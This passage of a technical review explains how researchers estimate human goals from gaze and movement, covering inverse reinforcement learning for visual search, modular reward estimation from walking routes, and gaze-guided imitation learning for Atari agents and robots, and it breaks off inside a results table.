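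HAT, ScanDiff and the model in *Unified Attention Modeling for Efficient Free-Viewing and Visual Search via Shared Representations* (2025) can each handle both free viewing and search. Researchers did apply reward learning to at least one other task before direct prediction became the main approach. *Human Scanpath Prediction in Target-Present Visual Search with Semantic-Foveal Bayesian Attention* (2025) credits Chen and colleagues with extending it to people answering questions about pictures.

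The newer models still explain little about why people stop searching. On pictures without the target, Guo and colleagues' model at first averaged 15.5 fixations, while people averaged about 5.6. The researchers corrected this by adjusting a threshold until the average length matched people's, but giving every scanpath the same suitable length worked about as well. Giving up is one of the more revealing decisions in a search because it depends on how a person weighs the time spent against the risk of missing the target.

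### What the learned reward means

Yang and colleagues mapped the reward their model predicted for looking at each part of a picture, and interpreted the maps as showing which objects people prioritise when they look for a given target. Their examples support this interpretation. In one picture, the laptop had a high reward when the target was a mouse, and the monitor did when the target was a television. In a street scene, other cars had a high reward during a search for a car, while a conspicuous stop sign had almost none unless it was the target.

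Yang and colleagues also switched off the belief map for one kind of object at a time. The model found knives less efficiently without the map for cakes and more efficiently without the map for forks. Cakes therefore helped it find knives, while forks distracted it, probably because they look like knives in peripheral vision. When the target was a microwave, refrigerators drew the model's gaze to the space on top of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the context in which people expect to find each object.

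This is good evidence about where people look for things, but not about what they want. A person searching for a mouse may get nothing from seeing a laptop except a better idea of where the mouse is. Suppose that finding the mouse has a reward of 10, nothing else has any reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. If a look at the laptop gives an 80 per cent chance of finding the mouse with the next look, and a look at the window gives a 10 per cent chance, counting only that next look,

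Q(laptop) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2

Q(window) = 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9

The person strongly prefers to look at the laptop, although the laptop itself has a reward of zero. A model that learns a separate reward for every look can assign the laptop value that comes entirely from the mouse. It would then predict the same looks even after someone told the person that the mouse was by the window.

Yang and colleagues infer that people plan their searches, even though these take only a second or two. Their results give this some support. A policy that maximised total reward over the scanpath had a Sequence Score of 0.422, while one that maximised only the next look's reward had 0.375. However, they had learned the reward together with a policy that maximised the total, which gave that policy an advantage. The lengths of people's saccades also fitted the policy that maximised only the next look's reward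 slightly better.

Another problem with GAIL is that the discriminator's reward changes as the policy improves, because the formula for D compares people's looks with the policy's. In the example of the mouse, suppose the policy looks at the keyboard 80 per cent of the time, the monitor 15 per cent and the window 5 per cent. The keyboard's reward is now log(0.6 ÷ 1.4), or −0.85, while the monitor and window each have −0.41. The keyboard has the lowest reward even though people look at it most, because the policy looks at it too often.

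If the policy matches people perfectly, p equals q everywhere and the ideal discriminator D outputs 0.5 for every look. Every look then gets the same reward, log 0.5 or about −0.69, so the reward can't be used to rank looks. Yang and colleagues subtract a penalty for steep changes in D to speed up training, but it has no effect here because D is constant. The policy can still look at the keyboard more than the window, but the reward no longer reflects that preference.

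In practice, imitation is imperfect, partly because of the bonus for unpredictability. For a single look, the policy settles where the difference in reward between two places is

r(first place) − r(second place) = w × log(policy's share for the first ÷ policy's share for the second)

where w is the weight of the bonus. With a weight of 1, the policy in the example ends up looking at the keyboard 43 per cent of the time, the monitor 34 per cent and the window 23 per cent. The rewards now rank the places in the same order as people's looks, which is some defence of the maps. But the gap between keyboard and window is 0.64, and it falls to about 0.15 if the researcher reduces the weight to 0.1. People's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the size of the gap cannot measure how much more they want to look at the keyboard.

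With maximum entropy IRL, the reward does not collapse when the model imitates people perfectly. For the same shares of first looks (0.6 for the keyboard and 0.1 for the window), Mathe and Sminchisescu's formula would still give the keyboard a reward that is log(0.6 ÷ 0.1), or 1.79, higher than the window's. For a single look, though, the reward only restates how often people look at each place.

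The sign of the GAIL reward is arbitrary too. Since D is always below 1, log D is always negative, so every look counts as a loss. If this were literally the searcher's reward, a searcher free to stop would do best not to look at all. The alternative −log(1 − D) also gives more human-like looks a higher reward, but it is always positive, so the searcher should keep looking forever. The searcher in Zelinsky and colleagues' model can't choose when to stop. It always makes six saccades, even if it finds the target sooner.

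Zelinsky and colleagues acknowledge that GAIL makes reward depend on how well the model imitates people. They still think reward is the right concept, because search is essential to survival and probably relies on the most basic ways of controlling behaviour. That is a reasonable hypothesis about people, but their model's success is weak evidence for it, since models without reward now predict search better by most measures.

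Although these models use inverse reinforcement learning, they mainly predict fixations from a known target rather than infer the target from fixations. A reward attached to outcomes would also have to predict what people do when the stakes change. People paid much more for finding the target and fined for missing it would probably search longer before giving up. Yang and colleagues' reward could not predict this, because they trained it only on successful searches and included no information about payment, mistakes or time. Zelinsky and colleagues planned to vary the kinds of reward used in training, but a direct test would also have to vary what the searchers stand to gain or lose.

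## Estimating reward from how people walk

Looking around takes little effort, so a glance at an object is weak evidence of how much a person wants it. The route a person walks across a cluttered room is better evidence, because a step towards one object is often a step away from another. Researchers can use these routes to estimate the rewards for outcomes, such as reaching an object or bumping into one, rather than the rewards for looking.

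The main difficulty is the number of possible situations. Suppose the positions of the nearest target, the nearest obstacle and the edge of the path each have 121 possible states. A model that combines all three has 121 × 121 × 121 states, or about 1.8 million, and a person crossing a room takes too few steps to visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Modular inverse reinforcement learning models each subtask separately, so it has only 363 states.

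### The first version

Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, introduced the method, with modules much like those of Sprague and Ballard's simulated walker. For each module, their program first calculates the action values Q₁ that the walker would have if the module's reward were 1. Doubling a module's reward doubles all its action values, so the walker's total is a weighted sum:

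Q(s, a) = w(targets) × Q₁(targets) + w(obstacles) × Q₁(obstacles) + w(path) × Q₁(path)

Only the three weights remain unknown. The program finds the weights that make the walker's recorded actions most likely under the softmax.

Rothkopf and Ballard tested the method on a simulated walker whose weights they knew. For nearly all the weights they tried, the typical error in the estimates was below 0.15, on a scale where the three weights sum to 1. One 40-metre walk, which supplied 300 actions, was enough for a good estimate. The estimates were much worse with fewer than about 20 objects along the walkway, because the walker then encountered too few different situations.

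The simulation also showed why it can be better to estimate goals than to average routes. A walker rewarded only for avoiding obstacles wandered off in a different direction each time, so its average route would have been misleading, but the program still recovered the walker's weights. But the program and the walker had the same modules, states and actions, so the test could not show whether the method works on people, who may divide up the task differently.

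### Rewards that fade with distance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, applied the method to people. They replaced the calculated action values with a simple formula:

Q(s, a) = the sum, over all objects, of r × γᵈ

Here r is the reward of the object's module, γ is that module's discount factor, and d is the walker's distance from the object after the action. All obstacles share one r and one γ, as do all targets. The program treats the path as a row of markers, which it removes as the walker reaches them.

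Suppose a walker has these values, which are close to the averages that Zhang and colleagues estimated:

| Module | r | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Obstacle | −0.42 | 0.68 |
| Path | 0.40 | 0.94 |

A target floats beside an obstacle, just off the path. A step towards them would put the walker at a distance of 1 from the target, 1 from the obstacle and 2 from the next path marker. A step along the path would make those distances 3, 3 and 1.

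Q(towards the target) = 0.18 × 0.77 − 0.42 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.94² ≈ 0.21

Q(along the path) = 0.18 × 0.77³ − 0.42 × 0.68³ + 0.40 × 0.94 ≈ 0.33

If these are the only two options, the softmax gives the step along the path a probability of 0.53 with η at 1, and 0.77 with η at 10. For a walker who didn't mind obstacles, the obstacle terms would disappear and the values would be 0.49 and 0.46, so the step towards the target would be slightly better. Keeping to the path here is therefore weak evidence that a person minds obstacles, but a whole route contains many steps.

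The discount factor matters as much as the reward. In the example, an obstacle's influence halves about every 1.8 units of distance, a target's every 2.7 and the path's every 11. Close up, the obstacle matters more than twice as much as the target, but beyond about seven units the target matters more. The rewards alone therefore don't determine which module has the most influence on the walker at a given moment.

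At a single distance, reward and discounting can also substitute for each other. An obstacle with a reward of −0.30 and a discount factor of 0.80 has almost the same effect at a distance of 2 as the obstacle in the table, but a weaker effect at 1 and a stronger one at 3. Researchers need to observe people at several distances to tell the two apart.

To estimate the rewards and discount factors, the program looks for the values that maximise

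the sum, over all steps, of [η Q(action taken) − log Σ exp(η Q(each possible action))] − λ × (the sum of the sizes of the rewards)

The part in square brackets is the log of the softmax probability of the action the person took. The last part is a penalty that favours explanations with few active modules. A module's reward stays at exactly zero unless moving the reward away from zero improves the fit by more than λ per unit of reward. Zhang and colleagues interpret λ as a limit on how much a person can consider at once, since a driver may pass hundreds of objects but respond to only a few. In their data, the best penalty was close to zero because there were only three modules.

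If the discount factors are fixed, the formula has no false peaks, so a program that keeps improving the rewards will reach the best ones. This isn't guaranteed when the discount factors vary too, so the program tries a grid of discount factors, finds the best rewards for each combination and keeps the best combination overall. With 20 candidate values for each of three modules, it would have to search for the best rewards 8,000 times.

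### Why the scale of reward is arbitrary

In the part of the formula that measures fit, η and the rewards appear only as a product. Rewards of 0.18, −0.42 and 0.40 with η at 10 predict exactly the same steps as rewards of 1.8, −4.2 and 4.0 with η at 1. The fit therefore can't distinguish a walker who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares little but chooses carefully. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, describe the same ambiguity in a model of people pursuing a series of subgoals, where assuming a larger reward has the same effect as assuming a more confident chooser. If η is known, the choices do determine the scale of the rewards, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves, though other ambiguities remain.

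Researchers usually set the scale by convention. Rothkopf and Ballard required their weights to sum to 1. Without such a rule, if a walker always took the best action, larger weights would always make the record more likely, so the estimated weights would grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues set η to 1 by default, then rescaled the rewards they reported so that their sizes sum to 1. The penalty also depends on fixing η, because otherwise the program could shrink every reward and raise η to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing the predictions.

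The published rewards are therefore shares, which limits comparisons between people. If Ann's share for targets is 0.18 and Ben's is 0.36, Ben may want the targets more than Ann does, or he may want them just as much and mind obstacles less. The shares also don't show how consistently a person chooses. The walker in the example could take the better step 53 or 77 times in 100 with the same published rewards.

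### Twenty-five people in a virtual room

Zhang and colleagues analysed the routes of 25 students who walked through an 8.5 by 7.3 metre virtual room, wearing a headset that also tracked their eyes. A grey path led across the room. Twelve blue spheres floated around it as targets, and 12 red cubes floated around it as obstacles. An object disappeared when the student walked into it. The set-up resembled the 2007 virtual walkway, but its path was curved and narrow.

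Each student did four tasks: follow the path, follow it and avoid the obstacles, follow it and collect the targets, and do all three. They received no money. Walking into a target played a fanfare if the task included collecting targets, and hitting an obstacle sounded a buzzer if the task included avoiding obstacles. Otherwise, the only sound was a soft pop. Everyone did the tasks in this order, so practice may have affected the results, although there was no obvious effect of order in another experiment that varied it in the same environment.

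Each student crossed the room four times under each instruction, with a different path and arrangement of objects every time. For each instruction, the program estimated the student's rewards and discount factors from three walks and then predicted the route of the fourth, whose layout it had not seen. Each walk supplied only about 100 choices, which the program treated as choices among 16 directions.

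In one test, the researchers simulated a walker with the estimated values crossing the room many times, choosing each step by the softmax. The simulated routes often split where going left or right round an obstacle was about equally good, and the student's actual route generally followed one of the branches. The full model also came closest overall to the number of targets and obstacles that people walked into.

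In another test, the researchers put the model in the student's position at each step and measured the angle between the direction it chose and the student's. A model that chose directions at random would average 90 degrees. The table gives the average error in degrees.

| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian IRL, without modules | 53.87 | 53.37 | 59.86 | 51.09 |
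| Estimated rewards, discount factors fixed at 0.99 | 18.19 | 27.63 | 28.61 | 31.63 |
| Rewards fixed by the instruction, estimated discount factors | 17.66 | 27.66 | 29.97 | 29.80 |
| Full model, with both estimated | 17.94 | 27.39 | 26.98 | 27.65 |

The researchers needed both tests, as the model with discount factors of 0.99 shows. Its errors in direction were only moderately larger than the full model's, but when it walked the whole route by itself, the number of objects it hit did not change with the instructions as people's did. The step-by-step test misses such failures because it returns the model to the student's position after every step, so errors can't build up. That test also can't be used to measure how consistently people choose, because the model always takes the action with the highest Q, and that action is the same whatever η is.

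### What the estimates add to knowing the task

The modular model did much better than standard Bayesian IRL, which is good evidence that modules help when data are scarce but weaker evidence that people's minds work in modules. The standard method had to learn about very many states from about 300 choices, and its discount factor was fixed. It did badly even when people only had to follow a path, a task with little to divide into modules.

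The model with fixed rewards is a more informative comparison. It gives each relevant module a reward of 1, or −1 for obstacles, and gives irrelevant modules no reward. In the full task, its error was 29.80 degrees, about two degrees more than the full model's. It achieved about nine tenths of the full model's improvement over standard Bayesian IRL without estimating how much a person valued one thing over another. Much of the full model's fit therefore seems to come from knowing what the students had been told to do.

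The discount factors complicate this comparison, because the model with fixed rewards still estimated them for each person. A discount factor can partly substitute for a reward, so the simpler model's discount factors may account for some of what the full model attributes to reward.

Estimating rewards helped most when people had targets to collect, reducing the error by three degrees in the task with the path and targets. It made hardly any difference in the task with the path and obstacles. When people only had to follow the path, the model with fixed rewards did very slightly better than the full model, which estimated rewards even for objects that had no part in the task.

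Combining tasks gives stronger evidence for the idea of reward. Zhang and colleagues took each person's obstacle reward from the task with the path and obstacles, and their target reward from the task with the path and targets. They averaged the path reward across the two tasks, rescaled all three rewards, and compared them with the rewards estimated from the full task.

| Module | Combined from two simpler tasks | Estimated from the full task |
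|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| Obstacle (size of the negative reward) | 0.415 | 0.422 |
| Path | 0.408 | 0.398 |

The discount factors also agreed to within about 0.01. Estimates that only summarised the routes in each task would probably not have matched so closely. The match suggests that people keep much the same relative values in a more complicated task, so a researcher could predict how they will balance goals they have so far pursued separately.

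But these are averages over 25 people, and averages can match even if individuals change from task to task. The students also walked in the same room, with the same kinds of objects and sounds. Zhang and colleagues propose testing whether the values stay the same when the number of obstacles or the look of the surroundings changes. The rewards of irrelevant objects were not stable even between these four tasks. That is a problem for applying the method outside the laboratory, where no instruction establishes which objects are relevant.

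A stable reward estimate may also describe a habit of steering. Zhang and colleagues note that their formula resembles the artificial force fields that engineers use to guide robots, in which targets attract and obstacles repel. Rothkopf and Ballard had objected to similar models of human walking because it was unclear what the forces represented. The 2018 study did not compare its model with a force model, so its results don't show that reward predicts routes better than attraction and repulsion do.

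The formula treats obstacles more like forces than rewards. A true action value assumes that the person will act well, which means walking around an obstacle and avoiding a collision. The formula instead assumes that the person will walk straight to each object, so it includes a penalty for the obstacle anyway. The estimated reward therefore measures how strongly people keep away from obstacles, which may differ from how much they would mind hitting one.

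### What three modules leave out

The researchers chose the three modules themselves, and they acknowledge that people may divide the task differently. Engineers face similar choices when they use inverse reinforcement learning to teach robots to move among pedestrians. According to the review *Social robot navigation*, some pick the relevant features by hand, while others have a neural network learn them.

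The model of the virtual room has no module for effort, which is plausibly one of the factors that affect how people walk. Rothkopf and Hayhoe point out that the detours people make on rough ground use energy. Without that module, a person's reluctance to walk further would probably appear as a lower discount factor for targets, so a low discount factor could mean that the person is impatient, tired or unwilling to turn.

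The modules may also affect one another. Tong and colleagues, who studied gaze in the same environment, found that people told to avoid obstacles collected slightly more targets than people told only to follow the path. They also looked at targets about 7.5 times per walk, compared with fewer than 5. Likewise, people told to collect targets avoided more obstacles. Zhang and colleagues consider such effects on the routes small enough to treat the modules as independent. The match between combined and full-task rewards doesn't establish whether they are, because it involves only objects that the instructions made relevant.

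Gaze gives another reason to doubt that the list of modules is complete. Zhang and colleagues report that close to half of people's fixations fell on neither the path nor the objects, while Tong and colleagues put the share at about 40 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these looks served purposes with little influence on the route, since three modules were enough to reproduce it fairly well. This may be true, but an average error of nearly 28 degrees leaves room for other influences. Tong and colleagues suggest that people may have been checking the general layout of the room, or looking between several objects to see them all in peripheral vision. In the second case, the looks would serve the listed modules even though they fell on neither the path nor an object.

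Although the headset recorded gaze, the reward estimates used only people's movements. The program assumed that people knew how far away every object was, so a student who bumped into a cube without noticing it would seem not to mind obstacles. The gaze recordings might help correct this mistake, though people can also notice a cube in peripheral vision.

Zhang and colleagues propose, as future work, first estimating rewards from how people walk and then using those rewards to infer people's uncertainty from their gaze. This could help separate priority from uncertainty, which gaze data alone cannot do. The arbitrary scale of the estimated rewards would not necessarily prevent this. Under Sprague and Ballard's rule, the next look goes to the module where not looking would lose the most reward, and multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which module that is.

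## Adding gaze to demonstrations when machines learn from people

The reward estimates from the virtual room did not use gaze, but robotics researchers have combined gaze with actions. Their machines learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing a task. The person may wear an eye tracker.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the two main ways to learn from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the person's action in each situation, without any reward. The other way is to estimate the person's reward with inverse reinforcement learning, then train a policy to collect it. Cloning takes less computation, but the network has no examples to follow once it makes a mistake. The networks that copied people's fixations in visual search had the same problem.

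Gaze can provide evidence about the person's reward, guide a network to the parts of an image that matter, and save computation by letting the machine process only a small region in detail. A robot that gets better at finding a cup, or finds it with less computation, may still have learned nothing about what the person wanted.

### A ladle between a bowl and a plate

Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, set up a task in which a person's action could not reveal the goal. Participants had to place a ladle either to the right of a yellow bowl or to the left of a red plate. The bowl and plate stood side by side on a table, so the ladle could end up in the gap between them under both instructions. A robot that saw only the placement could not determine where to put the ladle if someone moved the bowl and plate apart.

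The researchers recruited 20 people, half of whom had worked with a robot arm before, but excluded four from this task because of poor eye tracking. Each person demonstrated the task both with their own hands in front of the robot's camera and by moving the robot's arm by hand. On average, people looked longer at the object named in their instruction. The difference was statistically significant except when the experienced users moved the robot's arm.

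To estimate the reward, the researchers assumed that it depends on where the ladle is relative to each object. They placed five points on and around each object, one at the centre and four at the corners, and gave each point a weight w:

R(x) = the sum, over all points, of w × exp(−(distance from x to the point)² ÷ σ²)

A large weight on the points to the right of the bowl means that the person wants the ladle there. Bayesian IRL gives every set of weights a probability instead of picking the best one, and Saran and colleagues used gaze to set the probabilities before considering the placement:

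P(R | placement, gaze) ∝ P(placement | R) × P(R | gaze)

The last factor penalises a reward function for each pair of objects it ranks in the opposite order to their looking times. The penalty is the longer looking time divided by the shorter. Suppose someone looks at the plate for 2 seconds and at the bowl for half a second. A reward function that depends only on the plate gets no penalty, while one that depends only on the bowl gets a penalty of 4. The published formula sets P(R | gaze) equal to minus the total penalty. This is never positive, so it can't be a probability, but it makes sense as a log probability. On that reading, the plate-only reward function is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the bowl-only one. Those odds don't change if the placement fits both equally well.

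The rule is crude when looking times are similar. If the person looks at the plate for 1.1 seconds and the bowl for 1 second, the plate is still three times as probable. The rule also treats looking time as a sign of how much an object matters, but only the placement shows whether the person wants the ladle near that object or away from it.

The researchers tested the method on sets of one and five ambiguous demonstrations. The program estimated the reward, then chose where to put the ladle in 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. The table gives the policy loss, the amount of reward the program's choices missed, based on what the person had been asked to do.

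| Demonstrations | Bowl, without gaze | Bowl, with gaze | Plate, without gaze | Plate, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, moving the robot's arm | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.666 | 0.225 |
| One, by hand | 0.486 | 0.098 | 0.184 | 0.120 |
| Five, moving the robot's arm | 0.619 | 0.329 | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| Five, by hand | 0.678 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.021 |

Adding gaze reduced the loss in all eight comparisons. For five demonstrations by hand, Saran and colleagues report an average improvement of 67 per cent. The improvement was 93 per cent for the bowl and 42 per cent for the plate, where the loss was already small without gaze.

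In every row, the two losses without gaze add up to about 0.7. One would expect this from a program that can't determine which object matters and happens to favour one, so it does well under one instruction and badly under the other. Five ambiguous demonstrations were no better than one. With gaze, the two losses add up to between 0.07 and 0.36.

This is good evidence that gaze can resolve an ambiguity about reward that an action leaves, though it comes from very few demonstrations. The instruction also named the object, which alone may have drawn people's eyes to it. Someone following their own plan might look at it less. A single demonstration with the bowl and plate far apart would also have removed the ambiguity, without an eye tracker. The test didn't require the program to estimate how strongly the person preferred one outcome to another.

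### Eye movements and language models' answers

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores an answer by how much people would like it. The network learns from pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) describes a reward model that receives both the text and predictions of how a reader's eyes would move over it. Existing programs make these predictions from the text, without recording the eye movements of the people who compared the answers, and supply one to five numbers for each word or part of a word.

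The programs calculate the numbers from the text alone, so the numbers contain no information about which answer a particular person preferred. They can still help, because the programs learned from other readers' eye movements something that the reward model would otherwise have to learn itself. Recorded eye movements could contain more information. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) is a later eye-tracking dataset on language models' answers. But a reader may reread a sentence because it is impressive, wrong or hard to follow, so recorded gaze would be difficult to interpret without knowing which answer the reader chose.

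### A penalty for ignoring what the player looked at

Much of the research on gaze as a guide to what matters in an image uses old video games. The public dataset Atari-HEAD contains 117 hours of gameplay and eye-movement recordings from four people across 20 Atari games. The games paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so players had time to look at whatever mattered before they acted.

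Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, used this dataset to train networks with an extra penalty. For each frame, the program calculates how the network's activity is spread over the image. If g is the share of the player's gaze at a place and f is the share of the network's activity there, the penalty is

the sum, over all places, of g × log(g ÷ f)

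In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose 80 per cent of the player's gaze is on the ball and 20 per cent is on the paddle. A network with 10 per cent of its activity on each has a penalty of 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log 2, or about 1.80. If the network's share of activity on the ball rises to 40 per cent and its share on the paddle stays at 10 per cent, the penalty falls to 0.69.

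Players may use things they don't look at, by remembering them or seeing them in peripheral vision. Saran and Short therefore wanted a penalty that would leave the network free to use other places. Their formula achieves this only partly. The network's shares add up to 1, so activity elsewhere leaves less for the ball, and the penalty reaches zero only when the two maps match exactly. But the penalty is only part of what training tries to reduce:

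total = (1 − α) × error in predicting the player's actions + α × gaze penalty

With a small α, the network can keep activity elsewhere if this helps it predict the actions. The gaze maps came from a second network trained to predict the human players' gaze. Once trained, the first network can play without gaze data.

With 15 minutes of recorded play per game, the penalty improved cloning in 19 of the 20 games, by an average of 95 per cent. More than half of that average comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200, an improvement of 1,100 per cent. Without this game, the average is 42 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

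Saran and Short tried several values of α, an advantage that plain cloning did not have. They also compared their method with AGIL, an earlier method that gives the network a gaze map as an extra input. AGIL improved on cloning by 10 per cent with 15 minutes of play and by 52 per cent with 300 minutes. When they gave AGIL's larger network a second copy of the image instead of the gaze map, it still improved on cloning by 28 per cent with 300 minutes, so about half of AGIL's benefit at 300 minutes came from the size of the network.

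Gaze may be more useful at some moments than at others. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020) describes a network trained to switch the gaze map on or off for each frame. Across six games, it used the map in 7 to 37 per cent of frames. In Breakout, it did so as the ball came back towards the paddle, when the player had to act. The researchers report that their network did better overall than AGIL, but AGIL predicted the players' actions more accurately in four of the six games.

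### Better reward or better features

Saran and Short also added their penalty to T-REX, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that learns from ranked play. Its network gives each frame a reward. Training compares short clips of play, A and B, and adjusts the network so that the better clip tends to have the higher total reward:

P(B is better than A) = exp(total for B) ÷ (exp(total for A) + exp(total for B))

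If the totals are 3 for B and 2 for A, this probability is 0.73. After training, a separate program learns to play the game by collecting the estimated reward.

With 30 minutes of play, the gaze penalty raised T-REX's scores by an average of 390 per cent, but a few games again dominate the average. In Frostbite the score rose from 1 to 37, an improvement of more than 3,500 per cent, although cloning with gaze scored nearly 3,000 there. Among the 16 games for which a percentage exists, the median improvement was 71 per cent.

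T-REX got its information about which outcomes were good from the clip rankings, which Saran and Short based on the true game score, and not from the players' gaze. Knowing that a player looked at the ball doesn't help the network learn whether losing it is good or bad, but it does help the network find the part of the image that the score depends on. In Breakout, the reward network focused on the ball when trained with the penalty but not when trained without it.

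Two other results suggest that gaze mainly gave the networks better features, meaning better ways of describing the image. The same penalty improved cloning, which has no reward to learn. In a version of cloning that learns from the frames without the player's recorded actions, Saran and Short replaced the gaze map with a map of what had just moved on the screen, which contains nothing about the player's wishes. With 300 minutes of play, gaze improved the scores by an average of 344 per cent and motion by 213 per cent. Nearly all of this difference comes from one game, Centipede. Across the other 16 games for which both percentages exist, gaze and motion each improved the scores by about 108 per cent.

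The gaze in this experiment did not add evidence about which outcomes the players preferred. Better features can still improve the estimate of reward, because a network that detects the ball is less likely to attribute the reward to something else on the screen.

### Causal confusion

Gaze may also prevent causal confusion, in which a learner relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this mistake. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine drew attention to the problem in 2019.

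Suppose a driver brakes in 100 out of 1,000 frames of video, in ten stretches of ten frames, and a light on the dashboard shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. A network that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it is right in 98 per cent of frames. But when the network drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on.

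Saran and Short created a similar misleading cue by printing the player's previous action on the game screen. Plain cloning lost an average of 48 per cent of its score, compared with 34 per cent for cloning with the gaze penalty. In the game Alien, plain cloning fell from 1,575 points to 73, and cloning with gaze fell from 2,045 to 439. The gaze penalty reduced the confusion, but much of it remained. The penalty can help only when people don't look at the misleading cue. If a driver glanced at the dashboard every time they braked, their gaze data would lead the network to attend to the light there.

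### Gaze from people operating robots

Robots now commonly use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained such models with a gaze penalty much like Saran and Short's. Twenty people controlled a two-armed robot while watching its camera feed on a screen with a built-in eye tracker. They recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker and placing a pill in a case.

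The robot has three cameras, but operators could watch only one view at a time. A program calculated where the operator's gaze point would appear in the other two. In a check on five tasks, it succeeded for 71 per cent of images from the right wrist camera and 79 per cent from the left. When it failed, it used the centre of the image.

The researchers tested the trained models on 18 tasks with a real robot, making 100 attempts at each. The gaze penalty raised the average success rate from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent, and success improved on every task. When the researchers moved objects or added distracting ones, the penalty raised the success rate from 40.3 to 50.3 per cent. The robot needed no gaze data during these tests.

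On six of the tasks, they also replaced the operators' gaze with other targets for the model's attention.

| Target for the model's attention | Average success (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No target | 59.5 |
| Every part of the image equally | 49.5 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5 |
| Gaze predicted by an existing model | 67.2 |
| Operators' recorded gaze | 73.5 |

The uniform and central targets made the robot perform worse, so the benefit depends on directing attention to the right places. The existing model had learned to predict the gaze of people wearing head-mounted cameras. Its predictions gave more than half the benefit of recorded gaze and required no eye tracking of the operators.

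Success depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. At ten times the best strength, it fell to 58.0 per cent, slightly below the result with no gaze. The researchers may have chosen the best strength from results on these six tasks, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. But success on the other 12 tasks also rose, by an average of nearly 9 percentage points.

In a further test on simulated tasks, Pani and colleagues used the gaze of people who only watched demonstrations on a screen. This raised success from 57.9 to 69.6 per cent. The gaze was useful because it showed which objects the task involved, even though the watchers had no control over the robot.

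### Saving computation

Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Look, Focus, Act*, used gaze to make a robot's vision more like human vision, which is sharp in one place and coarse elsewhere. An operator wore a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes. The operator controlled two robot arms with their hands and a camera on a third arm with their head. One network learned to predict where the operator would look. The program then divided the image into small patches around the predicted point and larger ones further out.

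This needs only 20 patches, compared with 324 when the whole image is divided into small patches, and reduces the computation for vision by 94 per cent. Training the whole system was about seven times as fast, and producing movements was about three times as fast.

This did not lower the robot's success rate. Across six simulated tasks, the robot succeeded on average 74 per cent of the time with the sharp region, 70 per cent with small patches everywhere and 66 per cent with 20 equal patches. With distracting objects nearby, the figures were 51, 45 and 36 per cent. The comparison with 20 equal patches is the most useful because both methods do about the same amount of computation and differ mainly in where they put the detail.

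On a real robot, the results were closer. With the sharp region, the robot dropped a ball through a hoop in 62 per cent of attempts and put a toothbrush in a hole in 18 per cent, compared with 64 and 24 per cent with small patches everywhere. Chuang and colleagues used one operator per task and did not test a sharp region centred on something other than predicted gaze, such as the robot's gripper. Their results show that a robot can work with little visual detail if that detail is in a suitable place, but not that people's gaze is the best way to find that place.

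### How the equipment changes gaze

People look at a task somewhat differently when they demonstrate it through a robot than when they use their own hands. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) had 16 people pick up a fork or spoon and put it in a cup or on a knife rest. Eight of them used their own hands, a hand-held robot gripper, a robot arm that they held and moved, and a pair of robot arms, one of which copied the other's movements from a distance. The other eight used their own hands while seeing the scene either directly or through a headset.

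The researchers measured how often people's gaze was closer to the object they were picking up, or the place they were putting it, than to the hand or gripper. People looked more towards the remote-controlled arm's gripper than towards their own hand. Ishida and colleagues suggest this is because people couldn't feel where the gripper was. The headset group looked more towards their own hand when the headset showed the scene from above than when it showed it from eye level. Telling people to look at the objects partly brought their gaze back, but it also made the task more demanding for the headset group.

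The goal was the same with all the equipment, but state uncertainty changed, since people normally know where their own hand is without looking but have to check a remote gripper or a hand seen from an unusual angle. Anyone who estimated priorities from these looks alone might conclude that people with the remote-controlled arm cared more about the gripper and less about the cup. In 2019, Saran and colleagues noticed that people also kept glancing at the gripper when they moved the robot's arm themselves. This may be why gaze helped less with five of these demonstrations than with five that people did with their own hands.

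Ishida and colleagues then trained a robot to put the fork in the cup. They used the same movement recordings from the remote-controlled arm each time, but the gaze recordings came from different equipment. The table gives the percentage of 16 attempts that succeeded.

| Source of the gaze | Picking up | Placing | Picking up, with distractors | Placing, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 43.8 | 93.8 | 18.8 | 37.5 |
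| Own hands | 75.0 | 100.0 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0 | 31.3 | 75.0 | 18.8 |
| Robot arm held by the person | 37.5 | 62.5 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Remote-controlled arm | 0.0 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 18.8 |

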